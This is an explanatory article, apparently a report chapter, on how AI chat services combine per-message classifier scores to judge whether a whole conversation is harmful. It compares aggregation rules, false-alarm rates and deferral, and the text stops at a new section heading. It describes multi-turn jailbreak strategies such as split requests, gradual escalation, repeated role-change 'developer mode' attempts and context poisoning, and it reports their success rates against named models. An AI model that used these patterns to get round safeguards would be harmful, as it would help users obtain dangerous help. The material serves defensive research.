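# Combining Evidence Across Messages When Judging Whether a Conversation Is Safe

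## What it means to judge a whole conversation

Companies that run AI chat services check conversations for misuse, such as attempts to get instructions for a weapon, and for danger, such as signs that a user is thinking about suicide. Much of this checking is automatic and goes message by message. A guardrail, which is a separate classifier or model that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and can block it, takes in a message and returns a number or a label. But many decisions, such as whether to keep answering or whether to close the account, concern more than one message. The service therefore needs a way to combine many signals, most of them weak, into a single judgment. The method it chooses affects how many harmless users it stops and how many harmful conversations it misses.

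### From messages to a verdict

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, write a conversation as S = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), where each turn tᵢ is a user message uᵢ together with the assistant's reply rᵢ. A classifier gives each turn a turn score from 0 to 1 for how risky that turn looks on its own. The whole conversation has a label y(S), which is 1 if it violates the service's policy and 0 if it does not. The turn scores are easy to compute, but the service wants to know the label, which for most conversations nobody ever learns.

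Scores of this kind are generally available. OpenAI's moderation model, for example, gives developers a confidence between 0 and 1 for each of a list of harms, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. It scores the user's input and the assistant's output separately, so a developer who wants one number per turn has to combine them, for instance by taking the higher. A high score does not always mean that something has gone wrong, because a refusal can trigger a flag by discussing the harmful thing it refuses. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals in their own policies, not as an automatic block.

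The threshold is the lowest score at which the system acts. An aggregation rule combines the evidence from all turns so far into one judgment on the conversation. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) compares two of the simplest rules for predicting when online discussions will turn hostile. One takes the maximum of the predictions made after each comment, and the other takes their mean. Under the maximum, one mistakenly high prediction at the second comment is enough to mark a civil discussion as hostile, even if every later prediction is low. The mean stays high only if the warning signs appear early and persist.

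A service can also judge a conversation without scoring each turn. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) first tests detectors by scoring each turn alone and flagging the conversation if any turn looks malicious. It also tests them by joining all the turns into a single input. A model makes a whole-conversation judgment when it reads the text of the turns together, not only their scores.

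### When the judgment falls, and what it is about

A system can judge a conversation while it is happening or after it has ended. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that does both. In runtime mode, the assistant's reply stays in a private buffer while the monitor checks the turn, and the user sees the reply only if the check passes. In audit mode, the monitor replays a finished dialogue in order and records the first turn that broke each of its rules.

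Live judgment is harder because nobody knows how much of the conversation is still to come. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) call this an "unknown horizon" in *Wait! There's a Way Out*. After every comment, the system must either act on what it has or wait for evidence that may never arrive. Researchers in their field usually count a system as correct on a discussion that ends in a personal attack if it raises at least one alert before the attack. If the discussion stays civil, an alert at any point makes the whole discussion a false positive, so the system must avoid raising one after any comment.

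Agreeing on when risk first appears is also harder than agreeing on whether a conversation contains it. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that a safety system detected a smaller share of the risk when researchers scored it turn by turn than when they scored it by conversation. The system and the human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but they often placed its first appearance at different turns.

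A safety verdict may draw on evidence from much earlier messages and still concern only the next reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to take earlier signs of distress or harmful intent into account when it answers a later request that looks ordinary. Short safety notes can carry such signs over from separate conversations.

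A verdict can also apply to the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automated checks run on every request and review everything the model reads, including files and search results. For some kinds of flagged request, a less capable model answers instead and keeps answering for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. One early flag can therefore leave the less capable model answering many harmless requests.

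The judgments with the most serious consequences are about the user. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations in context. They can ban the user, and the company notifies the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to others. A rule that is good enough for deciding whether to word the next answer carefully may be far too crude for these decisions, because a mistake can mean that someone loses their account or is visited by the police.

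### Two ways of being wrong

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that a system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and is hard to interpret without knowing whether those items are messages or conversations. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) tested a formula for combining turn scores and counted results by conversation. The formula flagged 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.2%. A rate of 1.2% per message would be a much weaker result, because a message-level check could wrongly flag any of the many messages in a long conversation.

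Recall also depends on what the testers call harmful. Li and colleagues used one collection of dialogues in which a conversation counts as harmful only if the assistant's reply breaks the rules, and another in which the whole attack counts as harmful even if the assistant refuses at the end. A detector that ignores failed attempts would do well on the first collection and badly on the second.

Either error is easy to avoid if you accept more of the other. A system that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero, and some real guardrails come close to this. Li and colleagues ran four guardrails on each turn separately and counted a dialogue as flagged if any turn was. On the Chinese dialogues in their test, ShieldGemma-2B flagged only 0.7% of the harmless conversations but caught 8.7% of the harmful ones. GuardReasoner-8B caught 62.7%, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. Which is better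 depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a short formula can turn those harms into a threshold for flagging.

It depends too on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are in fact harmful. *StepShield* (2026), a study of AI agents that go beyond what they were asked to do, gives a worked case. Its best detector caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the others. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the test, so the share of alerts that were correct comes to

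0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) ≈ 0.60.

When only one case in a thousand is harmful, the share of the same detector's flagged cases that are actually harmful falls below 2%, because there are so many more harmless cases it can flag by mistake.

Low base rates are normal on a large chat service. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The rate per conversation would differ from both. OpenAI compares detection to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

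### Six conversations

The six conversations below show how aggregation rules differ. Each has six turns, and the system acts when a score reaches 0.7, the default threshold in Corll's formula.

| Conversation | Turn scores | What the user is after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Harmless |
| Split request | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Harmful |
| Novelist | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Harmless |
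| One-time attacker | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Harmful |
| Persistent attacker | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Harmful |
| Escalating attacker | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | Harmful |

The ordinary chat might be about a holiday or a spreadsheet. The split request is a distributed attack, an attempt to get harmful help in which no single message looks harmful enough to be flagged. The user breaks a forbidden procedure into innocent-looking questions and puts the answers together afterwards. The novelist is working on a thriller and at the third turn asks for a scene in which a character threatens to blow up a train. Flagging this conversation would be a realistic false alarm, since roleplay and creative writing were among the sources of the 121 false alarms that Corll counted. The one-time attacker asks outright for something dangerous at the third turn, gets no help, and goes back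 to small talk.

The persistent attacker also comes from Corll. In every message, this user tries to talk the model into a new role, such as an unrestricted "developer mode", and each attempt scores 0.5 in that scoring scheme. The escalating attacker starts with general questions and asks for a little more each turn, ending just below the threshold.

All six conversations are the same length so that a rule can't tell them apart by counting turns. Mishra and colleagues point out this flaw in CoSafe, a set of 1,800 test conversations that contrasts gradual attacks with direct ones. Every gradual attack in CoSafe has three user turns and every direct attack has one, so a program could separate them perfectly by counting turns. The six conversations differ from real traffic both in their equal length and in how many are harmful, which is four of the six. They can show which conversations a rule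 gets wrong, but not how often it will encounter each kind.

### What scores alone cannot separate

The ordinary chat and the split request have the same six turn scores, and so do the novelist and the one-time attacker. A fixed aggregation rule that uses only turn scores gives the same result for the same scores, so it will flag both members of a pair or neither, wherever the threshold is set. It therefore gets at least two of the six conversations wrong, one in each pair. Adding chance to the rule doesn't help, because both members of a pair would then have the same probability of being flagged.

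The designer can still choose which two. That choice should depend on how many of the real conversations with a given pattern of scores are harmful, and on how serious each error would be. The designer has little choice but to pass a row of 0.1s, because nearly everyone who produces that pattern is having an ordinary chat, and a rule that flagged it would flag most of the service's users. This means the split request gets through too. The right treatment of a single spike is less clear. Corll's test set included 60 conversations with one attack-like message among three or four innocent ones, all labelled harmless, and the formula let all 60 pass. That is defensible for isolated odd phrasing, but a real attacker who tried such a line once and drew the same scores would also pass.

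A system can tell the members of a pair apart only with information that the scores leave out. Sometimes even the full text of one exchange isn't enough. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks the model to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the site's interface or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers, and only the wider pattern of use shows which. A classifier that considers earlier turns when scoring the current one may give the two users different scores, in which case the system can tell that pair apart.

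Classifiers can still misjudge a conversation when they see all of it. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes a test with 60 pairs of short dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair end with the same message, but the earlier turns show that the speaker is quoting or opposing a harmful view in one, and endorsing it or recruiting for it in the other. A classifier given only the last message can't label both dialogues correctly, because it sees the same text twice. Given the full dialogues, the trained classifiers in the study still got at most two of the 60 pairs right, and they flagged between 55% and 72% of the harmless dialogues. The researchers wrote and labelled the dialogues themselves, so these figures don't show how well the classifiers would do on natural conversation. Other models do much better on other material. Mishra and colleagues found that a language model reading whole transcripts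 could separate their harmful conversations almost perfectly from harmless ones on the same topics.

No harmless conversation among the six has the same scores as the persistent attacker or the escalating attacker, so the choice of rule matters for these two. Flagging a conversation when any turn reaches 0.7 misses both and stops the novelist. Averaging the scores lets the novelist through, but it also misses the one-time attacker, the persistent attacker (who averages 0.5) and the escalating attacker (who averages 0.35). Adding up the scores can catch the persistent and escalating attackers, but an ordinary chat will also reach a high total if it goes on long enough. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 isn't safe either, because a real service will have harmless users who score 0.5 too. Two rules with the same false positive rate may therefore stop different groups of harmless users, such as novelists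 in one case and people who have long chats in the other.

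## How risk can be spread over several turns

Four of the six example conversations are harmful, and each shows it through a different kind of evidence: a single message, repeated attempts, a steady rise in risk, or parts that look harmless separately but are harmful together. In real conversations, a later message can also change what an earlier one meant, which a row of fixed scores can't represent.

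### Where the evidence lies

An openly harmful message is the easiest case because a classifier can detect the harm from that message alone. Including the surrounding turns mostly makes the harm harder to detect.

When a user tries repeatedly, each attempt adds a little evidence of risk. The number of attempts distinguishes this user from someone who once phrased a question badly, and the order of the attempts hardly matters.

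The order of scores matters a lot when risk escalates gradually. Suppose the escalating attacker's scores ran backwards, from 0.6 down to 0.1, as they might for someone who opens with an alarming question and then moves on to ordinary ones. The maximum (0.6), mean (0.35) and total (2.1) would all stay the same, so a rule that uses only those numbers can't distinguish a conversation that is getting worse from one that is calming down.

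In a split request, the harm comes from combining the parts. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Turn Too Late* that the assistant's replies are among those parts. The conversation may remain safe if the replies stay general, but detailed answers to the same questions can complete the attack. Some attackers also spread the parts over separate conversations. In *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) conclude that a monitor can reliably detect such attacks only by linking the conversations.

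Later context can make an earlier message look worse or better. Suppose a user asks how to find out when someone is usually at home, and three turns later mentions that this person has a court order against the user. The first question now looks much more dangerous. A question about lethal doses, however, looks less worrying once the user says they work at a poison control centre, although an attacker can make the same claim. A system that scores each turn only once, when it arrives, will miss both changes.

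A model that rereads the whole conversation could catch risks spread over several turns, but it may not. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics, not on safety. When the user raised a change to the task partway through, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points if the user adopted the change and by 8.1 if the user rejected it. Some recent models held up well on the coding tasks.

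### A definition of accumulated risk

Mishra and colleagues give a formal definition of what they call conversational risk accumulation. Let g(tᵢ) be the score of turn tᵢ judged alone, and τ the threshold for a single turn. Let G be a scoring function that also uses the earlier turns, with its own threshold θ. A conversation S shows accumulated risk if

1. y(S) = 1, so the conversation as a whole is harmful;
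2. maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ, so no turn crosses the line alone;
3. maxᵢ G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ for some G, so a score that uses the history does cross it.

When τ is 0.7, the split request, the persistent attacker and the escalating attacker meet the first two conditions. The one-time attacker fails the second because one turn scores 0.8, and the novelist and the ordinary chat fail the first. The definition depends on the classifier and its threshold, so the persistent and escalating attackers no longer qualify if τ is lowered to 0.5.

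The third condition is too weak, because a function that gives every turn of every conversation a score of 1 would satisfy it and be useless. To be meaningful, the condition must also require the same G to keep most harmless conversations below θ. Mishra and colleagues measure false positives when they test their own scoring systems, but the definition doesn't require it. The definition also doesn't specify G's inputs. G could detect the persistent attacker by adding up the turn scores, but it needs the text to detect the split request, because the scores there are identical to those of an ordinary chat.

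Mishra and colleagues divide accumulated risk into five types:

- **Fragmentation:** the user breaks a prohibited procedure into harmless-looking questions.
- **Aggregation leakage:** the assistant reveals facts that are innocuous one at a time but together expose something sensitive, such as a person's identity.
- **Behavioral conditioning:** the user reframes and presses a request until the assistant's refusals soften.
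- **Intent drift:** a conversation that began as routine help moves towards a prohibited goal through small, reasonable-looking steps.
- **Context poisoning:** the user plants misleading material in the conversation, such as text that imitates a policy, and later replies rely on it.

They do not show that the types are mutually exclusive, and say that this would take a labelled set of conversations and a check on how well annotators agree. Some types could overlap. A user who wears down refusals may well be shifting the goal of the conversation at the same time, and aggregation leakage looks much like fragmentation applied to personal information. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues let one attack method have several labels in their own classification. Two reviewers who assigned those labels independently agreed on 40 of the 45 methods.

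The types still help in deciding what a system should look at. For example, behavioral conditioning shows up partly in the assistant's weakening refusals, so a classifier that scores only the user's messages will miss some of the evidence.

### Are extra turns just extra tries?

Researchers disagree about why attacks over several turns work. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang et al., 2025) found that they are roughly equivalent to retrying a single-turn attack. Others hold that the gradual build-up itself contributes to their success.

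Simple arithmetic shows why retrying could explain a lot. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 0.41. A test that compared one message with five turns would therefore show about a fourfold increase even if the earlier messages had no effect on the later ones.

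How researchers count successful attacks therefore matters. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes a standard method that judges only the last reply and counts the whole conversation as one attempt, and a looser method that counts every turn as an attempt. *TRACE* (2026), a study of defences, counts an attack as successful if any turn succeeds, so an attack has more chances to succeed in a longer conversation.

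An attack's success can also depend on how much searching the attacker may do. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published attack methods, first with their original budgets of up to 50 exchanges with the target model, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the tighter limits cut the success rate of a method that can restart with new strategies from 56.6% to 31.8%. The rate for a method built on gradual escalation barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Searching accounts for much of the first method's success but apparently little of the second's.

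Li, Wulianghai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that risk can build up over several turns. They compared three ways of pursuing the same harmful requests. On GPT-4o, asking outright worked 12% of the time, asking again after refusals 18%, and escalating gradually 71%. Three other models showed the same pattern. In a second experiment, they kept the number of preparatory questions fixed and varied their order. On Llama-3, attempts succeeded 82% of the time when the questions rose in severity and 48% when they came in random order. But on two versions of Vicuna, an older open model, repeating mild questions worked exactly as well as escalating.

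Two things weaken this evidence. First, the retries repeated a plain request with small changes of wording, whereas Yang and colleagues' claim is about retrying an attack, which is a message already designed to get round a refusal. A plain request may keep failing however often someone repeats it. Second, the measured success rate depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of escalation on GPT-4o and recorded 86.8% success with the method's own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. A lenient judge could favour escalation if gradual conversations produce more replies that relate to the harmful goal without fulfilling it.

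*MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison on the first point. It tested multi-turn dialogues against single messages that a specialised attack model had written for the same harmful goals. Each got one attempt, and the dialogues succeeded more often. But each dialogue had between two and six turns, so retrying within a dialogue could still explain some of the difference.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that about half of the earlier user messages in a successful attack were enough, on average, to recover its progress in a new conversation. This supports a middle position, in which turns build on each other but not every step is essential. If turns were only separate tries, the last message should usually have been enough by itself.

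The evidence from attacks written by people is also mixed. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) draws on a public contest with prizes, which produced 4,371 attempts to trick an AI payment agent. Uchibeke replayed them on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, once with only the attacker's final message and once with the full sequence. At the levels where the agent could pay only approved recipients, nearly all the advantage of the full sequence came from one family of attacks that used forged receipts. Most other families did no better with the full sequence. The study covers only payments and tests a safeguard made by Uchibeke's company. Replaying fixed messages may also understate what several turns can do, since the attackers wrote their later messages in response to a different model's replies.

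Extra turns sometimes only give an attacker more tries and sometimes do more than that, depending on the attack and the model. A large gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates is not enough to tell which is happening.

### How often models give way

Conley and Chang (2026), working at the technology company Cisco, measured both rates for 15 commercial models in *Proprietary Problems*. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against six of these models.

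| Model | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Most models did worse over several turns, but all three Amazon Nova models did better. The two tests used different attack methods, so the difference in results can't be attributed to adding turns alone. The rates are also per attack rather than per conversation, and each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. Gradual escalation was the least successful of the five multi-turn strategies, at 20.0% across all models compared with 29.9% for role-play, so these results don't support treating escalation as the main danger.

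Newer models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In Wei and colleagues' tests on 159 harmful requests, one five-turn attack method succeeded on 13.8% of requests against GPT-5.6 Luna, 23.9% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. A second method succeeded on 8.2%, 11.3% and 26.4%, respectively. Continuing the first method's failed conversations for five more turns raised its success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.0%.

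A model's average result can hide a weakness in a particular scenario. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested models as attackers and defenders of AI agents. Overall, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of contests and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.8%. But in a repeat of the scenario about protecting a secret, Opus lost 30 of 60 contests and Gemini lost only 3, while in a scenario about false claims of authority, Gemini lost 26 of 60 and Opus lost none.

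A model can also get worse on single messages without getting worse over several turns. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful messages slightly less well than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

Conley and Chang tested models without the extra filters that a finished product may have, and those filters can make a large difference. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably breaking four leading models' safeguards. It found no general method that worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. But tests with prewritten conversations can make models look safer than they are. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that such tests exposed almost no failures in models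 released after the tests, while methods that learned from the target model's replies still found many.

### Which rule each view favours

If an attacker uses extra turns mainly to try again, each turn gives the service a separate chance to catch the attacker. Suppose a classifier flags each attempt with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It then flags at least one of five attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. This is a reason to flag the conversation when any single turn crosses the threshold.

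Assuming that the scores are independent is optimistic, because similar messages tend to get similar scores. The persistent attacker's messages each score 0.5, so none reaches 0.7, however many the attacker sends. Adding up the evidence works better for that user. Neither rule depends on the order of the turns.

The build-up view is a reason to use rules that take account of order or content. Giving recent turns more weight helps catch an attacker who escalates, because the mild opening would otherwise pull the average down. Catching a request split across turns requires a model that reads the whole conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) provides some support for using the history. In the three small open models it examined, internal states separated harmful from harmless conversations best when the model had the full conversation, and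 generally less well when it had only the latest message.

The dispute is about why attacks succeed, but an aggregation rule can only use what the service can see. Every message may stay below the threshold even when an attack succeeds purely by retrying, and an attack that depends on careful build-up may end with an openly harmful request. Knowing which patterns its classifier misses helps a service more than either theory does.

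Judging risk across several turns also requires knowing how often harmless users produce the same patterns. Someone whose reasonable question is mistakenly refused will often ask again, so a rule that counts attempts may stop them. A rule that looks for rising scores may also stop a chemistry student who naturally moves from general questions to specific ones.

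## Flagging a conversation when any message crosses the line

The simplest aggregation rule flags a conversation as soon as one turn reaches the threshold. With turn scores g(tᵢ) and threshold τ as before, the service computes after n turns

Mₙ = max(g(t₁), g(t₂), …, g(tₙ))

and flags the conversation if Mₙ ≥ τ. It only has to store one number, the highest score so far. That number can rise but never fall, so nothing the user writes later can lift the flag.

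With the threshold at 0.7, the maximum rule gets two of the six example conversations right.

| Conversation | Highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.1 | Correctly passed |
| Split request | 0.1 | Missed |
| Novelist | 0.8 | False alarm |
| One-time attacker | 0.8 | Caught at turn 3 |
| Persistent attacker | 0.5 | Missed |
| Escalating attacker | 0.6 | Missed |

All three missed conversations are cases of accumulated risk as Mishra and colleagues define it. A maximum rule with the same scores and threshold will miss every such conversation.

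Under the maximum rule, the persistent attacker's six attempts count no more than one. Corll concludes from research on retried attacks that persistence is the main signal to look for, but the rule cannot record it.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch the persistent attacker at the first turn and the escalating attacker at the fifth. It would also cause more false alarms, and longer conversations would have more chances to trigger one.

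### How false alarms grow with length

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags each harmless message with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless messages then has the same form as the chance that at least one of n attack attempts succeeds:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, the chance of a false alarm is 1.0% for a conversation of 10 messages, 4.9% for 50, and 18% for 200. While this chance is small, it is close to the number of messages times the false positive rate per message, so doubling the length roughly doubles it. To keep the false positive rate at 1% per conversation over 50 messages, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 5,000.

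Independence is a poor description of real conversations, because someone who writes one alarming but harmless message will often write another on the same subject. Suppose that 2% of harmless users work on topics that trip the classifier, such as crime fiction or toxicology, and that it flags 5% of their messages and nobody else's. The average is still 0.1% per message. But the share of 50-message conversations with a false alarm is now

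0.02 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 1.8%.

The rate falls from 4.9% to 1.8% because many false alarms occur in conversations that already have one. But 92% of the affected users get flagged. So the false positive rate per conversation can be low even when the service hardly works for one group of users.

When p is this small, correlation between false alarms can't raise the rate much above the figure for independent messages. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most n × p, which is 5.0% here, no matter how the false alarms are correlated.

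The growth also shows up in experiments. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) tested a detector that labels a text by whether it is closer to typical harmful or typical harmless examples. The test set had each request both as one complete prompt and as a series of user messages. The detector wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless complete prompts. When it checked the messages one at a time, and any flagged message blocked the whole conversation, it wrongly blocked 51% of the harmless conversations.

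Repetition probably isn't the only cause. Qiu and Li chose the threshold using complete prompts, and it may be useless for fragments, which are a different kind of text. A second classifier in the study had a false positive rate of 11% on complete prompts but flagged every conversation, harmful or harmless, under the any-message rule. The harmless conversations were also unusually difficult, because nearly half used harmful or toxic vocabulary for a harmless goal.

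When the first detector read all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest one, its false positive rate per conversation fell from 51% to 22%, and the share of harmful conversations it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. Both tests used the same aggregation rule, under which one trigger flagged the whole conversation. A service can therefore keep the maximum rule and still use earlier messages, by giving them to the classifier when it scores each turn.

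### Blocking one reply or marking the whole conversation

What a false alarm costs depends on how long the flag lasts. Take the 50-message conversation again, with independent false alarms at 0.1% per message. If the service blocks only the reply to the flagged message, it wrongly blocks 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 replies per conversation on average. If the first flag affects that reply and all later ones, reply k is affected whenever a false alarm has happened by turn k. The expected number of affected replies is then

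Σₖ₌₁⁵⁰ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] ≈ 1.25,

which is 25 times as many. Both services would report the same false positive rate of 4.9% per conversation.

OpenAI chose the short-lived version for at least one of its systems. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that the service may switch to a different model when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). It decides this separately for each message, and the switch is temporary.

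Anthropic's switch to a less capable model lasts until the user reverses it, and on the Fable models the same safeguards may then trigger again. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this can happen while the original request is still part of the conversation, and editing the earlier message often helps. When a classifier rereads the history with every request, a message that happens to trigger it once can keep triggering it, even if the service has no rule that a flag should last.

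A conversation can also end altogether. Anthropic lets Claude close some chats, after which the user can't add to them. Anthropic says the user can still start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message to continue in a new branch.

If the trigger is mainly evidence about the request, blocking that one reply deals with the problem, and the novelist can go on to the next chapter. If it is evidence about the user, later requests deserve suspicion too, which favors a lasting flag. Blocking single replies also lets a determined attacker try again with every message. A lasting flag prevents that within the conversation, but it achieves little if the attacker can open a new one.

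### When one answer does all the harm

The best argument for the maximum rule is that some harms are complete after a single reply from the assistant. Suppose the one-time attacker had received working instructions at turn 3. After three turns of small talk, the conversation's average score would be only 0.22, but the attacker would still have the instructions. The maximum would stay at 0.8 however many harmless messages the attacker added.

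The rule's flags are also easy to check. A human reviewer can go straight to the message that caused the flag and decide whether the flag was justified, which is harder when a verdict depends on twenty slightly suspicious messages.

Anthropic accepted many false alarms for this kind of reason when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic reported at launch that all the model's safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

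Two months later, the company rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and retrained it. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Improving the classifier helps a lot under the maximum rule because it makes a false positive less likely on every message. If a service cut its false positive rate per message by the same proportion, from 0.1% to 0.015%, the rate for 50-message conversations would drop from 4.9% to 0.7%. But the classifier still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists may be blocked repeatedly.

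The argument is weaker when the triggering message does no harm itself and only suggests that harm may follow. Waiting is then less harmful, and later messages may show that the flag was unnecessary.

### When the trouble may pass

Heated discussions are a good test of this, because people often calm down. Kim and colleagues studied how to predict personal attacks on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The best existing model, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2, estimates the probability of an attack after each comment and raises an alert the first time the estimate exceeds a threshold. This applies the maximum rule to scores that account for everything said so far.

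Part of the problem is how researchers train such models. The researchers know how each discussion ended but have no labels for the earlier comments, so they train the model to predict the ending from all the comments before the last one. The model becomes good at recognising that an attack is about to happen, but learns little about how tense discussions recover.

Kim and colleagues turned the task into a game to find out how people handle it. Nine student volunteers read discussions one comment at a time. After each comment, they could either reveal the next one or declare that the discussion was going to turn nasty. Half of the discussions did turn nasty. After a warm-up, each volunteer played two rounds of ten discussions and learned after each discussion whether they had been right. Together, the volunteers saw 84 different discussions in these rounds.

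The volunteers' false positive rate per discussion fell from 24.4% in the first round to 15.6% in the second, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same 84 discussions. But the volunteers also missed more of the attacks, with a recall of 55.6% in the second round, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the model's. The samples are small. In each round, nine people judged ten discussions each, half of them civil. That makes 45 judgments on civil discussions per round, so the volunteers improved from 11 false alarms to 7.

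The model's estimate of the risk averaged 0.61 when the volunteers raised an alert and 0.72 when the model raised one, so the volunteers don't seem to have been waiting for stronger evidence. They differed from the model in which tense moments they chose. The estimated risk fell with the next comment after 61% of the model's alerts, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alerts. The volunteers seem to have recognised when an argument was likely to cool down, although the only measure of tension here is the model's estimate, which may differ from what people perceive.

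Kim and colleagues then built a system that tries to do the same:

1. After each comment, the forecasting model estimates the probability that the discussion will end in an attack.
2. If the estimate doesn't exceed the threshold, the system waits for the next comment.
3. If it does, a second language model writes ten replies that might plausibly come next.
4. The forecasting model estimates the risk again for each of the ten continuations. A continuation counts as calm if its estimate doesn't exceed the threshold.
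5. If more than seven of the ten are calm, the system holds back its alert. Otherwise it raises it.
6. When the real next comment arrives, the process starts again.

The table compares this deferral mechanism with three alternatives on the full set of test discussions. All false positive rates are per discussion.

| Method | False positive rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 34.3% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
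| Deferral using simulated replies | 26.7% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| Deferral at random | 30.2% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Higher threshold, no deferral | 26.7% | 66.8% | 70.0% |

Deferral cut the false positive rate by 7.6 percentage points and recall by 7.7, so accuracy didn't change. Any service can reduce false alarms by raising its threshold, so the important comparison is with the last row. At the same false positive rate, deferral caught 1.6 percentage points more of the discussions that ended in attacks. Kim and colleagues also varied the number of calm replies needed for a delay. Deferral had higher recall at all nine settings, by 0.6 to 2.5 points, even though they had picked the competing thresholds using the test data, which favours the thresholds. The simulated replies therefore add information, but a stricter threshold would have achieved most of the reduction in false alarms.

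The mechanism seemed to hold back the right alerts. The estimated risk fell after 83.5% of the alerts it held back, compared with 55.3% of all the original model's alerts. In a discussion about celebrities who date much younger people, for example, one participant asked another, rather sharply, what their opinion actually was. The original model would have raised an alert, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the mechanism held the alert back, and the discussion stayed civil.

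The system can also miss a later attack because it looks only one reply ahead. In an argument about religion, nine of ten simulated replies were again calm. That prediction was right, and the real reply lowered the estimated risk. The system raised no alert after that, but the discussion ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness.

Deferral did worse on a second dataset, of discussions between Wikipedia editors. It lowered the false positive rate only from 36.7% to 35.3%, and a higher threshold gave both fewer false alarms and better recall. Deferral can only help if harmless conversations often look bad for a moment, and this dataset contains few arguments that become heated and then calm down, because it excludes discussions with rude comments before the end.

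That is plausible for an AI service dealing with an angry or upset user. It fits a request for weapon instructions poorly, because the service can't wait for the next message without also withholding its answer. An attacker's next message may well be calm, which doesn't undo what the assistant has already revealed.

### Requiring several warnings close together

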